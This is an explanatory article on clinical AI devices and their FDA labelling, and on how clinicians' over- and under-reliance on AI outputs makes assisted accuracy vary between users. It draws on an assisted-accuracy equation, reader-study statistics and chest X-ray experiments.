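# How clinicians' use of AI changes error rates, and how device labels could warn of it

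## What clinical AI devices do and what their labels are

Clinical AI devices are computer programs that analyse patient information, such as a scan, a heart tracing or blood test results, and produce an output for a clinician to act on. The output may be a mark on an X-ray, a risk score, an alert or a suggested diagnosis. With few exceptions, a doctor or nurse makes the final decision. The patient's outcome therefore depends on both whether the output was right and what the clinician did with it.

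The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the medical devices it has authorised that use AI. Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, followed by cardiology with 154. All but 61 reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. There are fewer distinct devices than entries, because an updated version can need a new authorisation. AuntMinnie's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices* reports that a team led by Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute identified 736 distinct devices among the 1,016 authorisations up to December 2024. About 84% of these devices help clinicians assess patients,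 for example in diagnosis or monitoring.

### Where the AI enters the decision

Imaging has the most devices and the clearest categories. Between January 2016 and October 2023, the FDA issued 140 clearances for 104 AI products that help interpret medical images, covering 37 diseases. A database published in 2024 sorts these products into five categories by their place in the clinical workflow. The category names all come from "computer-aided detection" (CAD), the older term for software that looks for abnormalities in images.

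Triage software (CADt) makes up 59% of the products. It analyses a scan before any clinician has looked at it and classifies it as suspicious or not. A flagged scan moves up the queue, and the radiologist then reads it in the ordinary way, with no mark on the image to show where the problem might be. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull work like this. So does software for large vessel occlusion, a blockage of a major artery in the brain. The FDA has sent healthcare providers a letter reminding them that this occlusion software does not diagnose and cannot rule out a blockage. The agency was probably worried that clinicians were taking the absence of an alert as an all-clear.

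Detection software (CADe) is the next largest group, at 19%, and is used later, while the clinician is reading the image. It overlays marks on the image, such as a box around a possible lung nodule. The clinician has to judge each mark and also search the rest of the image. Diagnostic software (CADx) leaves the searching to the clinician and supplies a score or category of suspicion, which the clinician weighs against a first impression. A combined type (CADe/x) both marks and scores lesions. The 14 breast imaging products span all four types, so two hospitals that both "use AI for mammograms" may be giving their radiologists quite different kinds of help.

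The fifth category (CADa) is autonomous. Its only application in the database is screening people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina. The software interprets photographs of the eye without a clinician's review, and a clinician then acts on the result, typically by referring the patient to an eye specialist.

Products also differ in how much information they give. Yes-or-no outputs are by far the most common, and numerical scores are about three times as common as categories such as "low" or "high" suspicion. Many products give no explanation, partly because triage software is popular, and a radiologist who doubts a triage flag has little except the scan to check it against. Products that do explain an output mostly show where the finding is. Five describe the finding in words, five supply measurements, and one retrieves similar images from its training data.

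Outside imaging, AI more often works from the patient's record. A program may calculate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alert the ward when the risk passes a threshold. The clinician then decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a general shift in clinical work from making decisions to reviewing AI outputs, with the clinician as the "final filter" who accepts, rejects or revises them. The agency adds that this arrangement relies on people to review outputs effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

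Large language models (LLMs), the text-producing models behind chatbots, change the order of events again, because the clinician first chooses what to tell the model and then decides what to keep from its output. A clinician can describe a case and get a list of possible diagnoses, or submit a plan and get a critique. Some systems draft a note or a reply to a patient for the clinician to edit.

The regulatory status of these tools is unsettled. A US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade news site, that the FDA had not yet authorised any device using generative AI, the broader class to which LLMs belong. But in June 2026 the company UpDoc announced clearance for what it calls the first medical software with patient-facing LLMs, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The two statements seem to conflict, possibly because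 they reflect different views of whether the agency cleared the platform's medical function or the language model that patients interact with. Software that drafts radiology reports is at an earlier stage. The company release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces a status that brings closer contact with the agency during development but no permission to sell.

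Much text-based advice never goes through FDA review. Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision-support software, a program that gives clinicians recommendations from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results, can fall outside the legal definition of a device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. Software that analyses images, advises patients or supports urgent decisions remains a device. The FDA can treat two very similar products differently. It does not intend to enforce device rules for a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation, but it does if the program also derives the findings from the image. The agency also does not review general-purpose chatbots, even when a doctor consults one about a patient.

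In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI devices. Its discussion paper assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group. Two of the imaging categories fit the scale of independence reasonably well, with detection marks near the low end and autonomous eye screening at the high end. Triage is harder to place because a radiologist still reads every scan, but the software determines which patients wait.

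### Standalone and assisted performance

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a test separates the sick from the healthy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Both can be calculated for a program, a clinician, or a clinician using a program, and the results can differ a good deal.

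Standalone performance is the accuracy of the AI's outputs before any clinician acts on them. Assisted performance is the accuracy of the clinician's final decision when the AI's output is available. Suppose 1,000 patients have a scan and 100 of them have the disease. The counts below, invented for illustration, are for one AI device and two clinicians who use it on these patients.

| | AI outputs alone | Clinician A with AI | Clinician B with AI |
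|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present, identified | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| Disease present, missed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Disease absent, wrongly called present | 90 | 81 | 18 |
| Disease absent, correctly cleared | 810 | 819 | 882 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 91% | 98% |

The device has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90% for both clinicians. Clinician A accepts nearly everything it flags. Clinician B accepts fewer of its flags, and so raises far fewer false alarms but misses ten more cases. Which clinician does better depends on the disease, since a missed stroke does more harm than an unnecessary second look, but a needless biopsy also does harm.

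The table also shows why flags are wrong more often than a figure of 90% might suggest. The device flags 180 patients, and half of them are healthy, because healthy people outnumber sick ones nine to one. In a screening clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 have the disease, the same device would flag 9 of them and 99 healthy people, so about one flag in twelve would be right. A clinician there could reasonably become more sceptical of flags than a colleague in a specialist hospital.

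The core study that the FDA requires to clear triage software, the most common type in the imaging database, tests the software's standalone performance. Evidence of how AI devices of any type affect patients is scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device on the FDA's list up to December 2025. He could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and only 3 had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

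### Relying on the output too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a doctor might feel a patient's regular pulse, read a computer report of an irregular rhythm, and sign the report anyway. In its guidance on decision support, the FDA describes this bias as a tendency to rely too much on a system's suggestion, and notes that it increases in urgent situations, when users lack time to consider other information.

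The bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. A commission error comes from following a wrong output, as when a doctor prescribes a blood thinner for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) that the computer reported but the patient does not have. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, cites a real-world study in which clinicians accepted wrong computer readings of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, with unnecessary drug treatment in 10%. An omission error comes from missing something because the AI did not flag it, as when a radiologist relying on triage software overlooks a small bleed on a head scan. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that clinicians who accept a system's guidance may stop looking for confirming evidence, and that this effect is reportedly strongest when the system reports a case as normal.

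Under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias, means disregarding correct outputs. For example, a doctor might dismiss an accurate warning that two drugs interact and prescribe both. Under-reliance gets less attention than automation bias, but it can harm patients just as seriously.

Clinicians also miss things without AI, so measuring how many mistakes it causes requires a comparison. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports one in which 120 medical students in their last two years prescribed for fictional patients on a simulated system. Every scenario contained one dangerous prescription. With no alerts, the students missed it in 49% of scenarios. When the system had alerts but failed to flag the dangerous drug, they missed it in 78%. Only the difference, about 29 percentage points, can count as the effect of relying on the alerts. When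 the alert was correct, the students still overrode it and prescribed the drug in 8% of scenarios, which is under-reliance. Few of them had any training in electronic prescribing, so the rates may not hold for practising doctors.

Overall accuracy can hide all of this. Clinician B in the table identified 80 of the 100 sick patients. She could have reached 80 by dismissing 13 of the device's 90 correct flags and finding 3 of the 10 cases it missed, or by dismissing 10 correct flags and finding none of the missed cases. Her sensitivity is 80% either way, but only in the first case does she find patients the device missed.

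### What counts as labelling

Manufacturers tell users about any of this through labelling, which US law defines more broadly than a label. FDA's *Device Labeling*, the agency's introduction for manufacturers, gives both definitions. A "label" is the written, printed or graphic matter on the immediate container of a product. "Labeling" is all labels plus any other such matter that is on the product or accompanies it. The FDA interprets "accompanying" liberally to cover posters, pamphlets, brochures and instruction books, including material that joins the device only after shipment. RAPS's *Promotion of FDA-Regulated Medical Products*, a handbook for regulatory specialists, traces this broad interpretation to a 1948 US Supreme Court ruling. An appeals court went further and held that most advertising is labelling too.

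Most AI devices are software and have no physical packaging. Their labelling consists mainly of the instructions for use, with the statement of what the device is for, the warnings and the summary of test results. People in the field often call all of these documents the "label".

People use those documents for different purposes. A hospital's buyers look at the performance figures before a purchase, perhaps to compare two products, and may never use the device themselves. Trainers turn the instructions into a talk or slides, and choose which warnings to include. The clinician who uses the device may know only what the trainer passed on and what appears on the screen. Hospitals also differ in how much they check the devices themselves. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres do a lot of internal scrutiny of AI tools. A small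 hospital without a team to do this presumably relies more on the manufacturer's documents.

Suppose the documents for the device in the table correctly give its sensitivity and specificity as 90% each. Clinician A's patients get close to those figures, but Clinician B's get a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. If the hospital hires a third clinician who reads the same documents, that clinician can't tell from the accuracy figures whether their own results will be closer to A's or B's.

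## Why the same device can perform differently in different hands

In *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) argued that the performance of AI devices will differ more between testing and practice than that of typical drugs and devices. A drug acts on the body in much the same way whatever the doctor thinks of it, but an AI device usually works through a clinician's decision. A regulator who tests the software alone has therefore tested only part of what determines the result. Gerke and colleagues call this approach the "product" view, and they want regulators to move towards a "system" view that includes the people and organisations around the software.

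### The case for looking beyond the software

Gerke and colleagues list staffing, skills, training, culture and workflow among the differences between settings. Each could affect how well a device works. A ward with a spare nurse might check a sepsis alert within minutes, while a short-staffed ward might leave it until the next round. A radiologist whose training covered the software's common mistakes knows which of its marks to doubt. Even an accurate output is too late to help if it arrives after the doctor has signed the report.

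Insurance payment can also affect how doctors use a device. If a regulator approved a device on the understanding that doctors could always overrule it, but insurers paid only for what it recommended, doctors would rarely overrule it.

Gerke and colleagues suggest that the same doctor's caution may also change over months of experience or even over a single day, and that doctors may develop alert fatigue, paying less attention to alerts after seeing too many. They also cite early computer-aided mammography, which failed to improve radiologists' accuracy in practice.

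Gerke and colleagues adapt an example from an FDA discussion paper. A program monitors a patient's heart tracing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and alerts the doctor when the patient is becoming unstable. After the maker retrains it, the program has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but it can now alert the doctor 15 minutes before the instability begins. A doctor who answers the earlier alert may find a patient who still seems well, and after a few such visits may start to discount the alerts. The retrained program could then help fewer patients than the old one. Gerke and colleagues argue that nobody can know whether this would happen without testing how users react.

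They also conclude, "perhaps paradoxically", that more autonomous systems may be more predictable, because fewer human decisions come between the output and the result. But people are still involved. For example, the FDA required the maker of IDx-DR, an autonomous eye-screening system, to train users to take good photographs.

The comparison with drugs is the weakest part of the argument. Gerke and colleagues cite no study that compares the variation in AI devices with that in drugs, and the effects of drugs also depend on people, since doctors choose the wrong dose and patients skip tablets. But the case for a system view depends on whether the differences between users are large enough to matter, even if AI is no worse than drugs, and a little algebra shows when they are.

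### An equation for assisted accuracy

Let *a* be the share of the AI's outputs that are correct. Let *r* be a clinician's chance of making the right decision when the output is right, and *w* the chance of making the right decision when the output is wrong. Assisted accuracy, *T*, is then

T = a·r + (1 − a)·w

The first term covers cases where the output and the clinician were both right, and the second covers cases where the clinician was right despite a wrong output. For a yes-or-no decision, a clinician with a low *r* is rejecting correct outputs, which is under-reliance, and one with a low *w* is accepting wrong outputs, which produces commission and omission errors.

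Now suppose that many clinicians use the device on similar patients, so that *a* is the same for all of them but *r* and *w* differ. A clinician's distance from the average *T* is *a* times their distance from the average *r*, plus (1 − *a*) times their distance from the average *w*. Squaring this distance and averaging over all the clinicians gives the variance, a standard measure of spread:

Var(T) = a²·Var(r) + (1 − a)²·Var(w) + 2a(1 − a)·Cov(r,w)

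The last term contains the covariance of *r* and *w*, which is positive if clinicians who do well with right outputs also tend to do well with wrong ones, and negative if they tend to do worse with wrong ones.

The numbers below are invented, and the two clinicians are not the ones in the earlier table. Clinician A accepts almost every output. Clinician B checks more, and so rejects a few more correct outputs but catches most of the wrong ones.

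| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision when the output is right (*r*) | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Right decision when the output is wrong (*w*) | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Assisted accuracy if 90% of outputs are correct | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| Assisted accuracy if 70% of outputs are correct | 74.6% | 85.4% |

With the AI's help, the two clinicians are equally accurate when the AI is about 89% accurate, so a hospital that compared them while the AI was 90% accurate would see almost no difference. If the AI's accuracy fell to 70%, perhaps because the hospital began using it on a different group of patients, B would be almost 11 points ahead, even though neither clinician had changed. For each point of accuracy the AI loses, A's assisted accuracy falls by 0.78 points (*r* minus *w*) and B's by only 0.22.

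If A and B are the whole group, the three terms of the variance formula at *a* = 0.9, in squared percentage points, are 7.29 for *r*, 6.25 for *w* and −13.50 for the covariance. They almost cancel, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is only 0.2 points. At *a* = 0.7 the terms are 4.41, 56.25 and −31.50, and the standard deviation is 5.4 points. A study of a very accurate device can therefore find little spread between users even if they differ greatly in how they handle its mistakes.

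The same equation applies to the retrained alert. If its sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same, so does *a* for a given mix of patients. But if doctors began to doubt the alerts and *r* fell by 10 points, assisted accuracy at *a* = 0.9 would fall by 9 points, and testing the software alone would not detect the drop.

Under full autonomy, nobody intervenes, so *r* is 1 and *w* is 0. *T* then equals *a* and doesn't vary between clinicians. This explains the claim that autonomy brings predictability, but a predictable result can still be poor. With an AI that is 70% accurate, removing the clinician would give 70%, which is worse than either A or B.

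### Accepting more and judging better

The sign of the covariance depends on why clinicians differ. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a general readiness to accept advice, whether good or bad, and the ability to tell good advice from bad. If clinicians differ mainly in readiness, those with a high *r* will have a low *w*, as with A and B, and the covariance is negative. If they differ mainly in ability, the better ones will be higher on both, and the covariance is positive, which adds to the spread.

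*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a change in readiness, although its participants were members of the public judging used-car prices. The AI combined separate assessments of a car's photographs and specifications, and was right 75% of the time. Some of the 240 participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments behind it. Seeing the assessments made people follow correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but override wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The equation gives a rise in accuracy from about 62.8% to 65.0%, because the AI was usually right. With the same changes in behaviour, the display would have lowered accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 55% of the time.

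So neither an overall improvement nor the rate at which users follow the AI shows that they have learned to judge it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two-thirds of cases and followed in two-thirds of cases. People reach 100% accuracy if they override exactly the wrong outputs, but 33.3% if they override only correct ones. A hospital that tracks how often its doctors accept an AI's advice would record the same figure in both cases.

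*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes two mistakes. A user may misjudge how often the AI is right in general, or may know this and still misjudge the case at hand. A label that states the AI's accuracy could correct the first mistake, but it would be much less help to a radiologist deciding whether a particular mark is a tumour.

### Four sources of spread

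The most obvious source of variation is differences between clinicians, some of which exist before any AI is involved. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors in a simulated intensive care unit prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. Given the same information about a patient, they chose widely different doses, and they changed the prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Measuring how much spread the device adds therefore requires testing the same clinicians without it. Even then, some of the spread will be due to chance. A clinician whose true accuracy is 90% will typically score about 3 points above or below that on a set of 100 cases. Estimates of *w* are much less precise because they rest only on the cases the AI got wrong. With ten such cases, the typical error is about 16 points.

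A second source is change within one clinician over time, which can go in either direction. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they read alerts carefully at first and later dismissed them by habit. One compared it to "whack-a-mole". Once someone stops reading the alerts, they are effectively working without the device, and their accuracy should drift back to its earlier level. Radiologists in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that as they used a chest X-ray tool, they learned where it tended to go wrong and rechecked those findings more carefully. That ought to raise *w* without lowering *r* much. These are people's accounts of their own behaviour, and the interviews did not measure how much accuracy changed.

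AI doesn't always make individual clinicians less consistent. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* measured how well radiologists agreed with their own earlier readings. Agreement was practically the same with AI (0.584) and without it (0.573), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Hospitals also differ in ways that can affect *r* and *w* for everyone who works there. Staff in a Chinese study of primary care, *AI-assisted hierarchical primary care and health equity among older adults*, said that alerts led to action when a named person had to follow them up and a referral route existed. Otherwise, one doctor said, an alert "may just stay in the system". Sites also differ in the training they provide. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 papers, studies that trained people on the specific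 tool reported more appropriate reliance, particularly among novices.

How often people use advice varies widely. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* found that clinicians' adherence to decision-support systems ranged from 17% to 74% across five studies. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one US health system acknowledged only 13% of a sepsis tool's alerts in 2023. But the kidney studies tested different systems, and the sepsis tool produced many false alarms, so not all of this can be attributed to the users. A proper comparison of sites would follow the same device at several of them and record its accuracy at each, since *a* can also differ between hospitals.

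The gap between test and practice is a different kind of variation, because it can shift everyone's accuracy in the same direction. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) compared how nine experienced radiologists, working without AI, read mammograms in an experiment and in the clinic. On average, they did significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another. Perhaps people take more care when a real patient is waiting for the result.

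It is difficult to use a laboratory study to estimate how much a device's performance varies in practice. The study might exaggerate the ordinary differences between clinicians and still miss the effects of understaffing or months of false alarms. Gerke and colleagues are probably right that the test setting can mislead, but it is hard to know in advance whether a study will overestimate or underestimate the variation.

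### How AI can narrow the spread

An AI device can also make clinicians more alike in accuracy. If they all accept nearly every output, their accuracy moves towards the AI's, and the least accurate clinicians can improve the most.

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) found a strong effect of this kind in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Thirteen ear, nose and throat doctors diagnosed 100 photographs of the eardrum, first alone and then, three months later, with the output of an AI that got the main diagnosis right in 95 of them.

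| | Without AI | With AI | Accepted the AI's advice when it differed from their first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors (3) | 78.7% | 89.7% | 66% |
| Senior residents (5) | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84% |
| Junior residents (5) | 54.4% | 86.6% | 80% |

With the AI's advice, the gap between professors and junior residents shrank from 24.3 points to 3.1. Senior residents overtook the professors, apparently because they accepted more of the advice and the AI was more accurate than any of the groups. The widest gap was then 7.2 points, between senior and junior residents, so the overall spread narrowed by less than the comparison between professors and junior residents suggests.

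The study's design also favored doctors who usually accept the AI's answer. Only five photographs came with a wrong main diagnosis, so a doctor who followed the AI every time would have scored 95%. At that level of accuracy, the variance formula multiplies the variance in *r* by about 0.90 and the variance in *w* by only 0.0025. Yi and colleagues also excluded any photograph on which their two experts disagreed, which probably removed many hard cases. The residents might lose much of their gain with a less accurate AI or more ambiguous cases.

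Other studies report more modest results. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, found that AI cut the accuracy gap between consultants and junior residents from 6.5 points to 5.0. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a review, concludes that AI generally narrows the gap between inexperienced and expert readers without closing it. However, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung nodule detection, found only one study that reported how much senior readers' sensitivity improved, and warns against concluding that juniors benefit more.

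Less variation between doctors isn't always safer. Doctors who all follow the AI will all repeat its mistakes, and a second opinion from one of them will be less likely to catch those mistakes.

### What the equation leaves out

A clinician's *r* and *w* change with experience, although the equation treats them as fixed. The decision to consult the AI changes too. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) followed 16 Kenyan clinics where clinicians could press a button to get advice from an LLM. They used it in 4% of visits at the start and 47% eight months later. The reasons people use such systems may also change. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 papers, mostly about systems built on fixed rules. Studies reported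 factors such as clinicians' confidence and experience more often after the first six months, and workarounds for a system's limitations after five years. Measurements from the first month of use may therefore not hold in the third year.

Case difficulty is a bigger problem for the equation. The Kenyan clinicians mostly asked for advice on challenging or unclear cases, so the AI's accuracy on those cases could differ from its accuracy over all patients. Cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where a person and an AI disagreed. A second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong. A low *w* can therefore mean that the clinician trusted the AI too much or that the cases were difficult. For the same reason, *w* may change when *a* does. The worked example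 assumes that both clinicians keep the same *w* as the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, which might not hold.

How rare the disease is matters for a similar reason. In the screening clinic described earlier, only about one flag in twelve was right, although the device's overall accuracy was 90%. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* describes how users in this situation can come to see a technically sound tool as a poor one. They may then dismiss the rare correct flag.

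Overall accuracy also gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight. Applying the equation separately to patients with and without the disease fixes this. For patients with the disease, *a* is the device's sensitivity and *T* is the clinician's assisted sensitivity, and for the others *a* and *T* are the corresponding specificities. Each clinician then has four values instead of two, and the two for patients with the disease are the hardest to measure. In that screening clinic, the device misses one sick patient in every 1,000 people screened, so a clinician would have to see about 20,000 people to encounter 20 such misses.

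## Experiments comparing clinicians with and without AI

In ordinary practice, a clinician may need years to encounter enough of a device's mistakes for researchers to measure how the clinician handles them. Researchers avoid this wait by running a reader study, in which they collect cases in advance and ask several clinicians, the "readers", to interpret them both with and without the AI.

*AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia* is a typical example. It used 119 emergency CT scans and six readers, ranging from residents new to heart imaging to specialists in it. Three readers saw the first 60 scans with the AI's colour maps of the heart muscle and the other 59 without, while the other three did the reverse. At least two weeks later, when they had probably forgotten most of the scans, both groups read them all again with the conditions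 swapped. Each reader therefore read every scan both with and without the AI, for a total of 1,428 readings. Readers can improve with practice, so if they had all started without the AI, some of that improvement would have looked like a benefit of the AI.

The researchers also need a reference diagnosis to check the readings against. A biopsy or a later scan sometimes provides one. Many findings have no definitive test, so a panel of experts decides the diagnosis.

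Readers usually rate how likely the disease is instead of answering yes or no. Researchers use the ratings to calculate the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and rating every patient with the disease above every patient without it gives an AUC of 1.

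### Readers, cases and the reader-by-AI interaction

Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, set out the standard statistical model for comparing two imaging tests. Here the two "tests" are reading without AI and reading with it. The AUC of reader *j* in condition *i* is

AUC_ij = μ + τ_i + R_j + (τR)_ij + ε_ij

The overall average is μ, and τ is the average effect of the condition. *R* is the reader's general skill, which is the same in both conditions. The error, ε, arises because a different set of cases would have given a different score and because the same reader might judge the same image differently another time. Everyone reads the same cases, so an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together, and the model therefore allows the errors to be correlated.

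The remaining term, τR, is the reader-by-AI interaction. It measures how far a reader's response to the AI departs from the average response, so it is the part of the model most directly related to human-factors variance. Subtracting a reader's score without AI from their score with it cancels out general skill and leaves the average effect of the AI, two interaction terms and some error. Both interaction terms have the same variance, so the variance of the readers' true gains is twice the interaction variance.

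Hillis and Schartz give an example in which the middle 95% of readers have true differences between −0.02 and 0.08. The interaction variance is 0.00033, which looks negligible. If the differences are gains from AI and follow a normal distribution, the average gain is 0.03, but about 12% of readers do worse with the AI. A paper that reported only the average would describe the device as helping radiologists. Recruiting more readers would make the estimate of the average more precise, but about 12% of readers would still do worse with the AI.

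Published studies seldom allow anyone to check for this because, as Hillis and Schartz observe, researchers rarely print the variance estimates. They recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general, but four readers are too few to show much about how widely such effects vary. Generalising beyond the readers in the study also takes more cases. In one of their examples, a study with five readers needs 213 cases to draw conclusions about radiologists in general and 126 for conclusions about those five alone.

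### 140 radiologists and 15 chest X-ray tasks

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, had enough participants to study how the effect of AI varies between radiologists. They analysed data from 140 radiologists in an experiment that Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report in full in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients for 15 findings, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart or a broken rib. They gave each finding a probability from 0 to 100%, and in half of the readings they could see the AI's probabilities.

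The experiment had two designs. In one, 107 radiologists recruited through remote-reading companies each read 30 cases with AI and a different 30 without. In the other, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 cases four times, with and without AI and with and without the patient's clinical history, in sessions at least two weeks apart. A radiologist's error was the difference, in points, between their probability and the average probability given by five experienced chest radiologists. The AI's effect was how much lower the error was with AI than without it.

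Across all 15 findings, AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, it ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. Without AI, the radiologists' errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points, so a change of about one point could noticeably change a radiologist's ranking. Every radiologist's sensitivity rose, by 1.9 to 11.8 points when averaged over the findings, but changes in specificity ranged from a 4.0-point fall to a 3.1-point rise.

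### Separating real differences from luck

Some of the raw spread was bound to be chance. A radiologist who happened to get easy cases with the AI and hard ones without it would appear to benefit greatly. Yu and colleagues corrected for this with a method called empirical Bayes, which pulls each person's measured effect towards the group average, and pulls harder when the measurement is less precise:

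corrected effect = (v·x + s²·m) / (v + s²)

Here *x* is the radiologist's measured effect, *s* is its standard error (the typical size of the chance error), *m* is the average effect over all radiologists, and *v* is the variance of the true effects. Yu and colleagues estimated *v*, which nobody can observe directly, by taking the variance of the measured effects and subtracting the average squared standard error, the part expected from chance.

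Suppose the average effect is zero, *v* is 1, and a radiologist's measured gain is 3 points with a standard error of 2. The corrected gain is 3 / 5, or 0.6 points. With enough extra cases to reduce the standard error to 0.5, it would be 3 / 1.25, or 2.4 points. If all the differences between radiologists came from chance, *v* would be about zero and every radiologist's corrected gain would be close to the average.

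After the correction, the half of the radiologists who benefited most gained 0.47 points on average and the other half lost 0.36. A perfect predictor of benefit would therefore separate two groups whose average changes differed by 0.83 points. Yu and colleagues tried to predict benefit from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. The radiologists predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points, and the others gained 0.09. None of the three characteristics reliably predicted benefit on its own either.

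Radiologists' skill without AI was also a poor predictor of how much they benefited from it. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more when Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure skill and benefit. But someone who does badly on a set of cases partly through bad luck will tend to do better on a second reading, with or without AI. When the researchers measured skill and benefit on separate cases, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remained more accurate with it.

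The AI's accuracy made a much larger difference. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points. The second group had only 371 readings, compared with about 176,000 in the first. For AI errors of the same size, radiologists generally did better when the AI's probability was too low than when it was too high. The X-rays the AI got wrong may also have been harder for people, so these figures can't isolate the effect of wrong AI outputs, as experiments that plant errors on purpose can.

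Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, qualifies the finding that no trait of a radiologist predicts how much AI helps. He converted the probabilities to yes-or-no answers for all 227 radiologists in the full experiment and added another trait, calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. On average, AI raised accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation less accurate without AI gained an extra 0.7 percentage points. Among equally accurate radiologists, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained an extra 0.5 points. These differences are sizeable next to the average gain of half a point, but neither was significant when Martin restricted the data to 140 radiologists meant to match Yu and colleagues' sample. The calibration result also weakened under another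 common measure of calibration, so it would be premature to choose a device's users by these traits.

### How radiologists combine the AI's view with their own

Agarwal and colleagues investigated why a capable AI helped radiologists so little. Their main analysis covers two broad findings, clouding of the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI's AUC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78% of the 227 radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. It did improve when they saw the patient's clinical history.

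Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when it gave an intermediate one. AI also helped when they had been unsure without it, but made them less accurate when they had been confident, and usually right, that the finding was absent. Overall, 48% of the radiologists improved with AI.

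Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people revise a probability. The model raises the radiologist's own odds and the strength of the AI's evidence to separate powers, which represent the weight the radiologist gives each, and then multiplies the results. An ideal reasoner would give both a weight of 1. They estimated weights of 0.88 for the radiologist's own view and 0.26 for the AI's evidence.

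Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI then produces a result that is four times as common in patients with the finding as in patients without it. If that result reflects information the radiologist hadn't already used, the odds should rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist goes up to only about 30%. Agarwal and colleagues call giving the AI's result too little weight "automation neglect", a graded form of under-reliance.

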